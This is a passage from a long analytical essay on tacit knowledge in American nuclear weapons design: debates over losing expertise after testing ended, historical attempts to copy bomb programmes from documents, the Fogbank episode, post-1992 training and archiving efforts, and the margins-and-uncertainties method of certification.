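Designers who said that their work depended on judgment, and that judgment depended on tests, were also defending their own jobs, which a test ban threatened. MacKenzie and Spinardi raised this objection themselves and admitted that some of their evidence came from a campaign against a ban.

Their notes cite a 1987 Livermore report to Congress on the role of nuclear testing, both for the number of scratched parts and for the statement that documents had never been exact enough for a factory to reproduce a weapon reliably. Its lead author was Miller, who also told them about the missing equations. These claims may all be true, but Miller and his co-authors were trying to persuade legislators that the laboratories could not manage without tests, so they had every reason to stress what documents could not do.

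The sociologists replied that the minority of weapons scientists who favoured a test ban did not deny that tacit knowledge mattered, citing Ray Kidder of Livermore and Carson Mark of Los Alamos in their notes. They added that the computing specialists, who might have been expected to defend their programs, did not claim that the programs were sufficient, and that some gave good reasons to think they were not.

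This is a fairly good reply to the charge that designers made the whole thing up, but it is less useful for deciding how much judgment the country needed, which was what the two sides in the laboratories disagreed about. Somebody can agree that designers have a skill they cannot write down and still think that maintaining an existing weapon takes little of it. McNamara (2006), in *TRUTH is Generated HERE*, points out that both sides of the test-ban debate had assumed since the 1950s that tests kept expertise alive. Supporters hoped that a ban would slow the arms race by limiting countries' ability to develop new weapons, and opponents warned that it would destroy the expertise behind the existing ones.

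More generally, the objection applies to any expert who claims to know more than they can say. If the designers could not put their judgment into words, outsiders could not directly check how much of it they had. Tests provided an indirect check during the Cold War, because a failed weapon embarrassed its designers. The end of testing made the designers' claims harder to check just as those claims became more important.

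### Whose knowledge it was

A different criticism accepts that much of the knowledge was tacit but holds that it belonged to a far larger community than the designers. Laura McNamara, an anthropologist who spent six years at Los Alamos, describes Cold War weapons work as a communal project that was more than the sum of its parts. In her account, people produce knowledge as they work on something new, so it changes when the work changes, and a laboratory cannot put it into storage. As the laboratories turned from designing and testing new weapons to monitoring ageing ones, their staff were losing some of the old knowledge but were also finding new ways to learn about the weapons.

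A single test could involve a large part of that community. Designers at Los Alamos had enormous influence over which research the weapons programme did, but they didn't build their own devices or run their own tests. Preparing a test could take several years, and a complicated one could cost tens of millions of dollars and occupy hundreds of people. McNamara lists designers, machinists, radiochemists, geologists, drillers, crane operators, electricians, security staff and secretaries among those involved. Diagnostic physicists worked out how to measure the explosion. She is confident that no single person ever understood everything about conducting a test.

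A list like this can overstate how many occupations matter for the argument. A test could not go ahead without a crane operator, but Los Alamos could hire another one. The occupations that matter are those with skills that people could learn only in the weapons programme, such as diagnostic physics and perhaps some of the machining. McNamara was also describing how the laboratory ran a test, which is different from knowing whether a design would work. And MacKenzie and Spinardi had themselves written about machinists' skill and about judgment that designers shared, so the disagreement is partly one of emphasis. Still, anyone who interviews mainly designers and the specialists who support their computing will hear mostly about the importance of designers.

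Tests also held these specialities together. In *Representing Time*, McNamara (2002) describes how the community renewed itself with each round of testing, as newcomers learned skills from their seniors. That apprenticeship ended when the tests stopped. A senior designer at Los Alamos complained to McNamara that lawyers have a bar exam and doctors have medical boards, but weapons designers had only ever had tests. "Now who certifies the experts," he asked, and who would certify their replacements?

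Meanwhile, the kinds of expertise that mattered at Los Alamos were changing. During the Cold War, the diagnostic physicists had been among the laboratory's most politically powerful groups. After 1992 the laboratory needed much less of their work and hired few new diagnostic physicists. By 2000 the average age of the technical staff in their division was forty-nine, and one diagnostic group had lost most of its members to retirement in four years. The laboratory's statisticians gained influence over the same period because, without tests, it needed other ways to state how confident it was that a weapon would work.

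McNamara therefore interprets the older specialists' warnings about lost knowledge partly as a defence of their standing. She compares the specialists to other groups who lose prestige when a new technology arrives and try to compensate by appealing to values that everyone around them shares, in this case confidence in the nuclear deterrent. The specialists could still be right that valuable knowledge was disappearing, even if they also minded losing their own place. They admitted to her that much of the technology at the test site was already becoming obsolete.

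MacKenzie and Spinardi had suggested that weapons designers' authority, which outsiders had seldom questioned, might be seriously challenged after a test ban, particularly if there was an accident. Writing almost fourteen years after the last American test, McNamara found that nobody had openly challenged the credibility of the deterrent, although many of the most experienced designers and engineers had left. This is weak evidence against the gloomier predictions, because the lack of a public challenge shows only that people still trusted the laboratories, not that the weapons would have worked.

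This side also has a conflict of interest. McNamara's paper appeared as a report of Sandia, one of the three weapons laboratories. By 2006 the laboratories were receiving several billion dollars a year to prove that they could do without tests. Their interest had reversed since 1987, when they stood to gain from saying that nothing could replace a test.

### What each side implies for leverage

Even if MacKenzie and Spinardi were right that a designer needed ten years to learn things that nobody could write down, a designer who threatened to resign would have little bargaining power over a laboratory that planned ahead, because it would have started training replacements years earlier. If designers work for thirty years after they finish training, a pool of fifty loses one or two a year to retirement. To replace them, the laboratory needs about seventeen people in training at any time, and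 one of them will finish roughly every seven months. When a designer resigns, the laboratory can therefore expect to have a replacement within months.

If all fifty left, nobody would remain to teach the trainees, and the laboratory might need ten years or much longer to replace them. Tacit knowledge therefore adds far more to the designers' collective leverage than to any one designer's, at least while the laboratory keeps training people. If it stops training them, each retirement makes the remaining designers more valuable, and the last few people with test experience could become almost as hard to replace as the pioneers.

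Secrecy adds to the delay. Gibson (2026), in *Transforming learning*, a Los Alamos publication, remarks that nobody majors in nuclear weapons in college and that the specifics can be taught only in a secure setting. Even the explicit part of a designer's training therefore has to wait until the laboratory has hired someone and the government has cleared them. This strengthens designers' bargaining position, because no outsider arrives ready to replace them. But secrecy also limits where they can work. An American designer who wanted to keep designing weapons could legally work for Los Alamos or Livermore and hardly anyone else, and the same government paid for both. In the formula, this makes *E*, the designer's own cost of leaving, high and so lowers the concession.

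For tacit knowledge to give designers leverage, the government also has to notice what it would lose without them. In 1993 Los Alamos brought together twenty-two leading current and retired staff for its fiftieth anniversary to discuss its future. One of them said that the "scary part" of a future without tests was that there would be no shortage of people willing to certify untested weapons, especially if they were certifying their own designs or wanted to please someone in Washington. If so, a careful designer who refused to certify a weapon had less leverage than the tacit-knowledge view suggests, because the government could find someone else to certify it even if it could not easily replace the designer's judgment. A bad replacement risked public failure while testing continued, but without tests the government might never find out that the replacement's judgment was worse.

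The same uncertainty can strengthen the laboratories as institutions. McNamara quotes Paul White, a Los Alamos policy analyst, who wrote in 1987 that national leaders' belief in their nuclear forces rested solely on scientists' assurances and credibility. If White was even partly right, a president would have found it very hard to ignore the laboratories if they jointly stated that they could no longer vouch for the weapons. This leverage depends on the government wanting the weapons, and a government that wanted to disarm might be content to see the designers leave.

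If McNamara is right that the knowledge was spread over many specialities, designers lose some of this leverage to other specialists, because any group with a rare and necessary skill could stop the work. Suppose that stopping the programme would cost the government 200 in the units of the earlier table, that five specialities could each stop it, and that leaving would cost them nothing. If each bargained alone and the government split the difference, each could ask for 100. Together they would be asking for 500 to prevent a loss of 200, so they could not all be paid that much. They would have to agree on how to share a smaller sum, which is probably harder for five professions than for fifty designers who know one another.

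The diagnostic physicists are the most awkward case for the view that tacit knowledge is power. They had rare skills, learned on the job and never fully written down. They lost influence because the government stopped testing and the laboratory needed less of what they knew, not because codification made them replaceable or machines took over their work at the test site.

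## Could a bomb programme be copied from documents?

Several governments have tried to build nuclear weapons with the help of records from another programme. Their results are some evidence of how much know-how those records contained. If a good description of a bomb were enough, a government with that description and access to the nuclear material should have finished far sooner than the Americans did. If it weren't, its scientists would have had to work out much of the rest themselves, and their copy might have differed from the original.

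Most of the dates and staff numbers in this table come from *Tacit Knowledge and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*. The first row shows the Manhattan Project for comparison.

| Programme | Sources of knowledge | Staff | Time to first success | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project | Published physics and its own research | About 3,000 technical staff at Los Alamos | 3 years (1942–45) | First test worked |
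| Soviet Union | Detailed description from a spy, no veterans | Leader asked for 70, needed many times more | 4 years (1945–49) | Very close copy |
| Britain | Over twenty Los Alamos veterans and a manual written from memory | Over 1,000 on weapons by 1952 | 5 years (1947–52) | Worked, but not an exact copy |
| Livermore | Los Alamos documents, few experienced designers | Core of about 40 at the start | 2½ years (1952–55) | First three tests disappointed |
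| France | Mostly its own research | Over 750 in 1957, tripling in two years | 5 years (1955–60) | First test worked |
| China | Soviet training and equipment, little help with design | Several hundred thousand in the whole effort | About 9 years (1955–64) | First test worked |
| Pakistan | Reportedly a proven Chinese design | Unknown | Several years to master the design | Tested in 1998 |
| Iraq | Purchased equipment and published research | Too few skilled people | Unfinished in 1991 | No bomb |

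### Two attempts to copy the American bomb

Klaus Fuchs, a German refugee physicist, worked at Los Alamos as a member of the British mission and secretly gave Soviet intelligence a detailed description of an American bomb. The description reached Yuli Khariton, who led the Soviet design work, and a few trusted colleagues in the second half of 1945. They were already working on their own design but decided that copying the American one would be safer. No Soviet scientist had worked on the Manhattan Project and nobody from it joined them, so this is about as close as any historical case to a test of whether documents alone are enough.

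The Soviet team needed four years. When Khariton asked for 70 people to staff the first Soviet weapons laboratory, officials asked why he needed so many. He later said that the team "had to do all the same calculations and experiments" as the Americans. Most of the trouble was in engineering and production, and in 1948 the laboratory brought in an experienced mechanical engineer as Khariton's deputy. The documents did help by giving the team the confidence to pursue fewer approaches at once than the Americans had.

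Khariton had an obvious reason to stress his own team's work once the world knew about the spying. The repeated calculations are also weaker evidence for tacit knowledge than they seem. Any team would have good reason to check information from a spy, and secrecy must have caused some of the duplication because only a few people saw the documents.

More than twenty British scientists had worked at Los Alamos, but they had left their written records behind, and in 1946 a new American law ended the collaboration. They wrote a manual from memory, which they hoped would let them reproduce the bomb "without all the laborious Los Alamos work". Fuchs was especially useful because spying had given him an outstanding memory of what Los Alamos had done. The veterans could list the bomb's components clearly, but between them they had not worked on every part of the job, and they could know what a finished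 component should be like without knowing how to make it. In 1944 planners had wanted fewer than 400 staff for reactors and weapons together, but by the start of 1952 the programme had more than 5,000, not counting industrial workers.

The British bomb worked in October 1952, although it was not an exact copy. The British changed the design on purpose, partly because they worried about carrying the weapon safely in an aircraft, so the differences are weaker evidence about tacit knowledge than they seem.

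Britain was also no faster than the Soviet Union, even though it had veterans and the Soviet Union had none. If working alongside experienced people mattered most, Britain should have been much faster. But Stalin gave his bomb enormous priority, while the British project had less money for producing nuclear material and had to compete with other parts of the government for skilled staff. The comparison therefore shows that the veterans' know-how was not the main factor in how fast the work went, but it doesn't show that they were of little use.

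### Good files and inexperienced teams

Livermore had better access to documents than any foreign government. Cleared staff could read what Los Alamos had written, and they did not have to wait for nuclear material because the United States already had a stock of it. But few of the laboratory's staff had designed a weapon before. Its core was about forty people from Berkeley, including about twenty postdoctoral physicists.

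Livermore's first two tests, in the spring of 1953, were fizzles. The first left the test tower standing. Livermore staff tried to pull it down with a Jeep, but Los Alamos photographers got there before they could. A third test, in April 1954, released less than a tenth of the energy Livermore expected. The laboratory had its first success in March 1955.

Dennis attributes Livermore's early failures partly to missing tacit knowledge. That may be right, but Livermore had also decided to try something more ambitious than copying Los Alamos, so its failures don't show that documents would have been inadequate for making a copy.

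Pakistan apparently did work from a supplied design. American officials have said that China gave it the detailed design of a bomb that had worked in a test, and that the Pakistanis still needed several years to master it. One official reportedly said that having a cookbook design "doesn't mean that you can make a cake on the first try". Dennis also cites news reports that in 1982 China supplied enough uranium for two bombs. If that is true, a shortage of material cannot explain the whole delay, and Pakistan would be some of the better evidence that a proven design was not enough. But this account depends on officials' statements and press reports, and outsiders don't know how many people worked on the copy or how urgently.

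In China's case, the obstacle was partly secrecy. The Soviet Union trained thousands of Chinese nuclear engineers, but the Chinese remembered the Soviet weapons designers as "mute monks who would read but not speak". When the advisers left in 1960, the two designers among them shredded their papers, but the Chinese could still read some of them.

### Buying the equipment

By the 1980s a government could buy much of what the first programmes had to invent. Manufacturers had built some of the necessary skills into machines, so users no longer had to learn them. By the mid-1990s computers as fast as those the American laboratories had used in the early 1970s were neither hard to get nor expensive, and companies sold programs derived from the laboratories' codes.

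Iraq's nuclear programme suggests that black-boxing had not made experts unnecessary. Iraq had money, plenty of computing power, a thorough collection of published research and a great deal of equipment from Western and Japanese companies. But when the Gulf War interrupted the programme in 1991, Iraq had no bomb and no final design for one. MacKenzie and Spinardi cite the judgment that the programme's weakness was a "lack of skilled personnel".

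In *Botching the Bomb*, the political scientist Jacques Hymans (2012) mostly blames the management. He recounts that Saddam Hussein had put Iraq's top nuclear scientist, Jafar Dhia Jafar, under house arrest for objecting to the jailing of a colleague. After Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, Saddam released Jafar and put him back in charge. The work went well until Saddam's son-in-law Hussein Kamel took control in the mid-1980s. Kamel set scientists against one another and demanded changes of technical direction whenever progress seemed to stall. In 1987 he asked Mahdi Obeidi, who led the centrifuge team, how long the first machine would take. Obeidi thought it would take two years but was afraid to say more than one, and Kamel gave him 45 days. The rushed machine broke on its first run.

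Jafar was evidently hard to replace, since Saddam wanted him back. This got him released from house arrest but had not protected him from it.

Hymans (2013), in *The Threat of Nuclear Proliferation*, finds a similar pattern worldwide. All seven dedicated bomb projects that began before 1970 succeeded, taking about seven years on average. Of the ten that began later, only three had succeeded by 2013, and those three took about 17 years, even though far more information was public by then. In the most extreme case, Libya bought blueprints for a bomb and a complete kit for a uranium enrichment plant from the network of A. Q. Khan, a Pakistani nuclear engineer. When Libya gave up in 2003, inspectors found much of the equipment still in its packing crates.

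Hymans argues that the early projects worked because scientists controlled their own work, and that most later rulers interfered too much. Even in Maoist China, General Nie Rongzhen, who ran the project, called himself a servant of the experts. But many countries with strong science had either built a bomb by 1970 or decided against it, so the later group contains more badly governed states. This selection effect would help to explain the slowdown, though Hymans could still be right about bad government. His explanation is also hard to separate from the one about skill. People who fear their boss and compete with their colleagues are unlikely to admit that they are stuck, so they learn less from one another.

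### Three physicists with a library

The best evidence that documents could be enough comes from Livermore. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Nth Country Experiment* (2019), the laboratory wanted to know what a few capable physicists could do with only unclassified information and no knowledge of nuclear weapons. Analysts used "Nth country" to mean whichever state might get the bomb next.

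In the spring of 1964 Livermore gave the design problem to two physicists who had just finished their doctorates, David Dobson and David Pipkorn. Robert Selden joined in 1965, and Pipkorn left in 1966. They could use the laboratory's computers but had to communicate with the supervising committee in writing, so that nobody's facial expression could give them a hint. Managers expected the project to last a year, but the finished design took until December 1966 and about three person-years of work. Dobson later recalled that James Frank, the experienced designer who edited the official 1967 summary, told them it would have made "a pretty impressive bang". The National Security Archive (2025) has posted the summary with large parts blacked out.

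This is good evidence that the pioneers' theoretical knowledge was no longer scarce. Three newcomers with a library had done a job for which the government had once assembled some of the world's leading physicists. But Frank said the three were in the top quarter of American physicists with doctorates, and he doubted that just any three physicists could have managed it. The summary also mentions possible security leaks, at the laboratory and in the open literature, but the censors removed the details, so outsiders can't judge how much any leaks helped.

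A paper design also leaves out most of the work. *Reexamining the Nth Country Experiment* (2012), a post on a historian's blog, points out that the physicists did not build a bomb. The official summary estimated that plants to produce the nuclear material would cost about $60 million, plus about $10 million a year for fuel and the salaries of several hundred people. In the Soviet, British, French and Chinese programmes, the worst difficulties mostly came when people tried to make things, a stage Dobson and Selden never reached.

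The physicists also needed someone to confirm that they had succeeded. They thought their design was credible without a test, but they learned only after their final briefing at Livermore that the laboratory agreed. A real Nth country would have had nobody like James Frank to ask, so it would have had to trust three beginners or use scarce material on a test. Frank believed that stolen blueprints might convey some basic facts, but that passing on the understanding behind them was much harder.

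### Centrifuges and stolen plans

R. Scott Kemp, a nuclear engineer at MIT and former State Department adviser, thinks governments have overestimated the know-how needed for another part of a weapons programme, the gas centrifuges that enrich uranium. *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* (Kemp, 2014) examined the history of twenty countries' centrifuge efforts and concluded that nearly any state could build the basic 1960s type without foreign help. Nextgov's *Expert* (2014) reports Kemp's finding that 14 countries had acquired centrifuges with "only a minimum of technical and human resources".

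In MIT News' *3 Questions*, Kemp says that the technological barrier disappeared during the 1970s and 1980s, but that a state must still know how to run a research and development programme. He thinks Libya lacked this knowledge and that Iraq may have too. His position is fairly close to Hymans's.

Kemp's estimates even suggest that documents can slow a programme down. Khan had stolen centrifuge plans from Urenco, a European uranium enrichment company. According to Montgomery's *Nonproliferation Implications of the Spread of Emerging Technologies*, Urenco had already abandoned the design, and the plans were incomplete and inaccurate and did not give the designers' reasons for their choices. Pakistan dropped its own plan for a simpler machine in favour of the stolen design. Kemp estimates that the copied design took six years to complete, whereas countries that developed simpler machines themselves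 took two years on average. Some of the difference must come from the harder design, and perhaps some from Pakistan's weaker industry, but Pakistan might not have attempted such a difficult machine without the plans.

Building centrifuges domestically also took tacit knowledge, but a team could acquire it by doing the work. Carrigan (2007), in *Learning to build the bomb*, describes how Iranian engineers had plenty of written information but still lost a number of centrifuges without knowing why. They eventually traced the failures to a simple habit of the technicians who assembled the parts. An experienced colleague could have warned them about it in a sentence and probably saved them weeks, but they found it without one.

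### Why the timings are hard to interpret

Every national programme in the table had to produce nuclear material as well as design a weapon, and production was a much larger job. At the American site at Hanford alone, the workforce building the reactors reached 45,000. A design team might have finished early and spent years waiting for material, or worked slowly because there was no reason to hurry. MacKenzie and Spinardi admit they can't tell how long the design work would have taken by itself. Livermore's two and a half years is the only figure that excludes production, and Livermore chose to start with a new kind of design.

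Outside the United States, first tests all seem to have worked until 2006, when North Korea's "essentially fizzled", in Hymans's words. This record counts against the view that designers' judgment came only from testing, since beginners who lacked essential judgment should have failed more often. Caution may explain the successes. A government that had spent years producing its first batch of material had good reason to choose a low-risk design and check it many times, while Livermore could take more risks.

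Later teams also knew that the task was possible. During the war, French, German and Soviet physicists were mostly less confident than their British and American colleagues that anyone could build a bomb, and the German and Soviet governments did not commit the necessary resources. After Hiroshima, Stalin turned a modest research effort into a top priority. Britain's test in 1952 helped persuade the French that a country of their size could build a bomb, and China's test in 1964 had a similar effect on poorer countries.

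Hydrogen bombs, which are much more powerful, followed a similar course. The United States took seven years to get from its first atomic test to its first hydrogen bomb test. The Soviet Union took four years, Britain five and China three, although France took eight. MacKenzie and Spinardi suggest that tacit knowledge mattered less for this second step. Knowing that there was a solution to find, which the Americans had not known, must also have helped the later teams.

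The pioneers revealed that a bomb was possible by building one that worked, and no security rule could have kept that secret. Before July 1945, they were valuable partly because they were willing to risk years of work on something that might have been impossible. Their successors never had to take that risk.

### Fogbank

Even an organisation that still has its own factories and files can lose know-how. The National Nuclear Security Administration, the agency in charge of American weapons laboratories and factories, needed a classified material called Fogbank to refurbish the W76, a Navy warhead. The United States had made Fogbank before, but the agency's engineers had to relearn how to make it.

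According to the Washington Examiner's *The Fog of War*, the engineers had a tentative process for making Fogbank by March 2007, but the material had problems in its final tests. In September the agency made Fogbank one of its main priorities, but that effort also failed. The engineers found a workable method a year and $69 million later. The Navy received its first refurbished warhead nearly a decade after the refurbishment programme began. The agency called the episode an example of "lost knowledge".

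NukeWatch's *Curating the Stockpile* says that people used the loss to argue for designing new warheads, but that the agency only needed to give Fogbank some emphasis. NukeWatch campaigns against new weapons, so it has a reason to play the problem down. It is right that the engineers recovered the method, but they needed several attempts, and they worked in an organisation that had been making warheads for decades. The original makers may simply have recorded too little, so the episode doesn't show that they could not have written the method down.

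Nobody recognised the value of knowing how to make Fogbank until late, which probably limited the workers' leverage. In 2007 a retired worker who remembered exactly how to make it might have been worth tens of millions of dollars to the agency, but probably nobody was paid on that basis while the plant was still making it.

### Replacing the pioneers

The Soviet Union, France and China all built bombs without much contact with anyone who had designed one before, so the pioneers could not have stopped them by refusing to help. Carrigan found that successful programmes almost always relied on their own nationals and almost never recruited foreigners for important work. Many of these scientists had trained abroad in civilian nuclear research. Five South African laboratory heads, for example, had trained at Argonne, an American national laboratory. Scientists trained this way brought home tacit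 knowledge from related fields and worked out the rest themselves.

This also limited what a veteran could earn by threatening to leave for another country. A government without experts of its own can hardly tell a real expert from a fraud. Hymans gives the example of Juan Perón of Argentina, who put the Austrian physicist Ronald Richter in charge of a secret nuclear programme and in 1951 announced that Richter had achieved controlled fusion. Richter had not, and Hymans describes him as part con man and part madman. Most of the Soviet weapons scientists who emigrated after the Soviet Union collapsed went to North America and Western Europe, although many people had feared that they would sell their skills to dictators.

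A government that already had nuclear weapons could replace its designers faster than a newcomer could train its first ones. The national programmes that succeeded without much outside help took between four and nine years, including the time needed to produce fissile material. Livermore took two and a half years to get a weapon to work and about four before others began to trust it. Replacing every designer at once would probably take longer, since Los Alamos was still running and Livermore could get some help from it.

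The leverage designers gain from such a delay depends on what the government needs in the meantime. In 1943, losing everyone at Los Alamos for four years would have meant no American bomb before the end of the war. By the 1960s the United States had thousands of working weapons, so the same delay would mainly have held up new designs, as long as nothing went wrong with the old ones.

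## Could training and archives replace retiring designers?

The last American nuclear test, code-named Divider, took place in Nevada on 23 September 1992. Grant (2021), in *Bridging Divider*, counts it as the country's 1,054th. The government still wanted weapons designers, but it had ended the testing through which they learned their trade. The laboratories had perhaps twenty years to find another way to pass on what the test veterans knew before the last of them retired.

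### Learning by testing

In *TRUTH is Generated HERE*, McNamara describes how novices at Los Alamos during the Cold War joined one group of specialists preparing a test, and took on more responsibility and risk as they became more involved. A round of design and testing could take from six months to five years, but McNamara found that the same skills came into use several times a year because the rounds overlapped. The military replaced its weapons after 15 to 20 years, so there was usually another weapon to design.

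George Miller, the Livermore designer who had complained about missing equations, learned this way. Miller (2025) recalls in *Stockpile Stewardship and Nuclear Testing* that in 1974, about two years after he became a designer, he joined a group working on part of a new bomb. The group was trying some new concepts without adequate design tools, and its design did not perform as expected. His managers put him in charge, and in about four months the group designed, built and tested a completely different version, which worked. By 1980 he had been responsible for more than a dozen tests.

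Miller was probably exceptional, since he later ran the laboratory, and his colleagues thought most designers needed five to ten years. But nobody who joined after 1992 has had quite the same experience as Miller, who saw a prediction fail in a nuclear test and found out within months whether his own was any better.

After nuclear testing stopped, one Los Alamos designer told McNamara that he and his colleagues had become "assessors" rather than designers. They studied old weapons for defects and decided which defects mattered, but could not check their judgments with a nuclear test.

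### The staffing gap of the 1990s

Los Alamos cut its workforce from about 15,600 to under 12,500 between 1993 and 1995. From 1993 to 1996 its weapons divisions hired about 115 scientists and engineers and lost more than 400. At Y-12, a weapons factory in Tennessee, the weapons programme hired 60 people and lost over 1,200. These hiring figures come from the Commission on Maintaining United States Nuclear Weapons Expertise (1999), usually called the Chiles Commission. Managers had mostly cut staff as a private company would, by hiring less and paying people to retire early. That saved money, but it removed many of the people who could teach and left the others with few people to train.

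Congress asked the Commission how the government could recruit and keep weapons experts without nuclear tests. Its members talked to more than 1,000 employees in about 75 focus groups, and 5,733 people completed its survey. They found that over 34 per cent of the weapons workforce was older than 50, compared with slightly over 20 per cent of scientists and engineers nationally. More than 60 per cent of designers at Los Alamos and Livermore were between 50 and 65.

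The Commission found no long-term staffing plan at any site. It did not think the programme was in crisis yet, but it warned of "a crisis of talent within the next 15 years" unless hiring sped up. It also worried that once hiring sped up, too few experienced people might have enough time to train the recruits.

Designers with rare skills should have been able to demand more money, but the Department of Energy's contracts limited what laboratory managers could spend on staff, so they could not easily match outside offers. In the earlier formula, *D*, the employer's loss if a designer left, was rising, but the managers closest to the problem could not offer a bigger concession. The Commission wanted to give them more freedom over pay.

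It also wanted to pay a reserve of former employees to come back for a week or two each year, and to use more retirees as teachers. Some current employees had complained that retirees preferred to do the work themselves.

One of the eight commissioners worked for Livermore's director and another had run Livermore's nuclear design work, so the Commission was not a neutral judge of whether the laboratories needed more money. But Gusterson's Institute for Advanced Study essay lists a third commissioner, the physicist Sidney Drell, among the advocates of a test ban. All eight agreed on the recommendations, and the age figures would be worrying no matter who had collected them.

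The problems had not gone away two years later, when the Panel to Assess the Reliability, Safety, and Security of the United States Nuclear Stockpile (2001) told the Senate that its latest work had revealed "deep morale and personnel problems".

### Archives and video interviews

The laboratories had started collecting records before the Commission met. Los Alamos set up an archiving programme in the early 1990s and worked with IBM and Xerox on ways to scan and retrieve documents. Livermore began a similar project in 1993. A year later it grew into a group covering the American weapons sites, the Defense Department and Britain's Atomic Weapons Establishment. The archivists collected drawings, memos, reports, mock-ups of devices and the input files for old simulations.

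Sandia also tried to record what veterans had never written down. It brought groups of them together to talk about old projects on video, then transcribed and indexed the recordings so that other staff could search them. Talking in a group was probably a good idea, because one person's story may remind another of something neither would have thought to write down. It would help less with habits none of them had noticed.

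Some veterans made their own archives. McNamara spent a couple of hours watching a retired scientist annotate data from a 1980s nuclear test. The scientist explained that many things could have affected the quality of the data, and that someone who had never worked on a test might not know to allow for them. "This is all in my head," he said. Collins would call this relational tacit knowledge, because the scientist was able to write it down. But it took an expert hours to annotate even part of the data from one test, and the United States had carried out more than a thousand.

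These projects often struggled for money. Managers praised the veterans' expertise in public, but none of the three laboratories committed to a full programme to preserve it. Most of McNamara's colleagues cared more about the weapons they had to maintain that year. Some people also doubted that maintaining them required everything the old designers and testers had known.

Secrecy was another obstacle, because the better a weapons archive can replace an expert, the more damage a thief can do with it. The French tobacco company did not have this problem with its maintenance manuals. In 1999 "Steal This!", an article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, alleged that the laboratories were building a computer network that would give a spy nearly every American weapon secret. The laboratories never built the network.

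McNamara's more basic objection was that a laboratory could not store knowledge. She thought archivists were saving objects people had used while working something out together. The people preparing a test understood a memo about it because they knew what had gone wrong that week and who had to fix it. A reader thirty years later might use the same memo to write a history, or to find out how somebody had collected a set of measurements, but could not use it as its author had.

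This seems more true of memos than of measurements. According to Miller, the laboratories now check their simulation codes against records of past tests. Designers in the testing era often had to adjust a code separately for each test, even within one family of designs. Today's codes can often match the results for a broad class of warheads with little adjustment, and scientists have used them to explain some results that puzzled the people who ran the tests. The codes still cannot match the whole record with a single approach.

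So some of the old data may be more useful now than when the veterans collected them. McNamara could fairly reply that this supports her argument, because the laboratories first had to build a new activity around the data, with far better computers and new experiments.

### TITANS and the Sandia interns

In October 1996, mid-career and senior designers at Los Alamos started the Theoretical Institute for Thermonuclear and Nuclear Studies (TITANS), a two-year classified programme for people with doctorates. Trainees attended lectures by experienced designers, wrote a thesis that other scientists reviewed, and defended it before a committee of senior designers.

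Sandia's Weapons Intern Program began in October 1998 with twelve people. McNamara says it lasted a year, though the Commission described it as a two-year course. The interns learned how the whole weapons programme fitted together, and from 2001 they could earn 21 credit hours towards a master's degree at a local university.

The thesis defence gave Los Alamos a new way to examine its designers. The examination was serious, because the committee knew the subject as well as anyone alive. But a trainee could pass by persuading the committee, even if a nuclear test might have shown that they were all wrong.

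The Commission said that peer review would now have to replace tests, and recommended using reviewers with test experience from both design laboratories. It approved of the courses but noted that nobody had decided how to measure whether they worked.

McNamara sat in on TITANS classes in 1999 and thought the course did more than teach physics. Some of the lecturers had been designing weapons since the 1960s, and they mixed their technical lessons with stories about lucky discoveries, embarrassing failures and colleagues who had solved problems that everyone else thought hopeless. One trainee, who had recently finished a doctorate in high-energy physics, told her he was "learning the lore" about how to do things and how not to do them. He was also working closely with two of the laboratory's most respected senior designers.

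The course's founders had feared that young scientists would think weapons research was out of date. McNamara found the opposite among the designers she met, although some of the people Gusterson interviewed at Livermore were bored by looking after old weapons. McNamara concluded that the stories made newcomers feel part of the laboratory's history and showed them how they might contribute to its future. She thought the laboratory needed this sense of belonging to preserve its expertise, but that belonging alone was not enough.

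Her evidence tells us more about whether trainees felt they belonged than about whether they became more skilled. People who sign up for a two-year course on weapons design are likely to be keen already, and she did not test whether they made better judgments afterwards. The lecturers also told stories about things that had happened to them or people they knew. Someone who joined in 2005 could repeat those stories but might struggle to answer a question about a detail that nobody had mentioned.

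Training through real design work could also cause political trouble. In 1998 Sandia planned to flight-test a guidance system for a bomb, and said the project was an exercise to maintain its engineers' skills. Critics accused the lab of getting around the limits Congress had set on weapon design, and the project ended abruptly.

Buffett (2013), in *Tacit Knowledge Involvement in the Production of Nuclear Weapons*, criticised the new arrangements at Livermore, arguing that neither the working environment nor the data system did enough to pass on or record tacit knowledge. The paper is not very strong evidence about Livermore. Buffett was an Air Force nurse who wrote it as a student at the Air War College, and it also claims that the Energy and Defense departments had not recognised the problem, which is hard to believe fourteen years after the Chiles Commission.

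### Turning confidence into a calculation

From about 2000, the laboratories tried to turn designers' confidence in a weapon into a calculation that others could check, using a method called quantification of margins and uncertainties (QMU).

The margin, *M*, is the gap between the performance scientists expect and the lowest performance that would be good enough. The uncertainty, *U*, is how far wrong their expectation could be. They compare the two, for example by calculating *M*/*U*. If the ratio is well above 1, performance should be good enough even if their expectation is wrong by as much as *U*.

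Suppose an engineer estimates that a bridge can carry 60 tonnes, and the heaviest lorry that will use it weighs 40. The margin, *M*, is 20 tonnes. If the estimate could be wrong by 8 tonnes, the uncertainty, *U*, is 8 tonnes, so *M*/*U* is 2.5 and the bridge is fine. A second engineer who thinks the estimate could be wrong by 25 tonnes gets 0.8 and wants to close the bridge.

The two engineers can now see that they disagree only about *U*, and their boss can ask them where the 8 and the 25 came from. This is a big improvement on each saying only whether they trust the bridge. It also makes it harder for either to win an argument by appealing to experience.

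But someone still has to choose *U*. For a weapon, scientists can base part of it on measurements and on how well their codes match old tests. The rest depends on their opinion of what the codes leave out, including problems nobody has thought of yet. QMU therefore puts some of a designer's judgment into words and numbers, but producing the numbers still requires judgment.

The government included the method in the laboratories' performance targets for 2004 and asked for a working version by 2010. A designer from the TITANS classes spent a sabbatical with the Los Alamos statisticians to learn more about uncertainty.

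The laboratories can also increase the margin, *M*, which Miller says they do at every opportunity. If the bridge could carry 100 tonnes instead of 60, the margin would be 60. The first engineer would get 7.5 and the second 2.4, and they would have little to disagree about. A larger margin makes an expert's fine judgment less important, so the expert can become easier to replace even if nobody has learned what the expert knew.

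Ray Kidder, the Livermore designer who favoured a test ban, suggested a different way to rely less on judgment. According to Gusterson, he wanted to replace ageing weapons with identical copies of designs that had already passed their tests, which is closer to what Russia does. Designers would then have fewer changes to assess, but factories would have to make exact copies for decades, and the trouble with Fogbank suggests this is not easy either.

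### The workforce in 2025 and 2026

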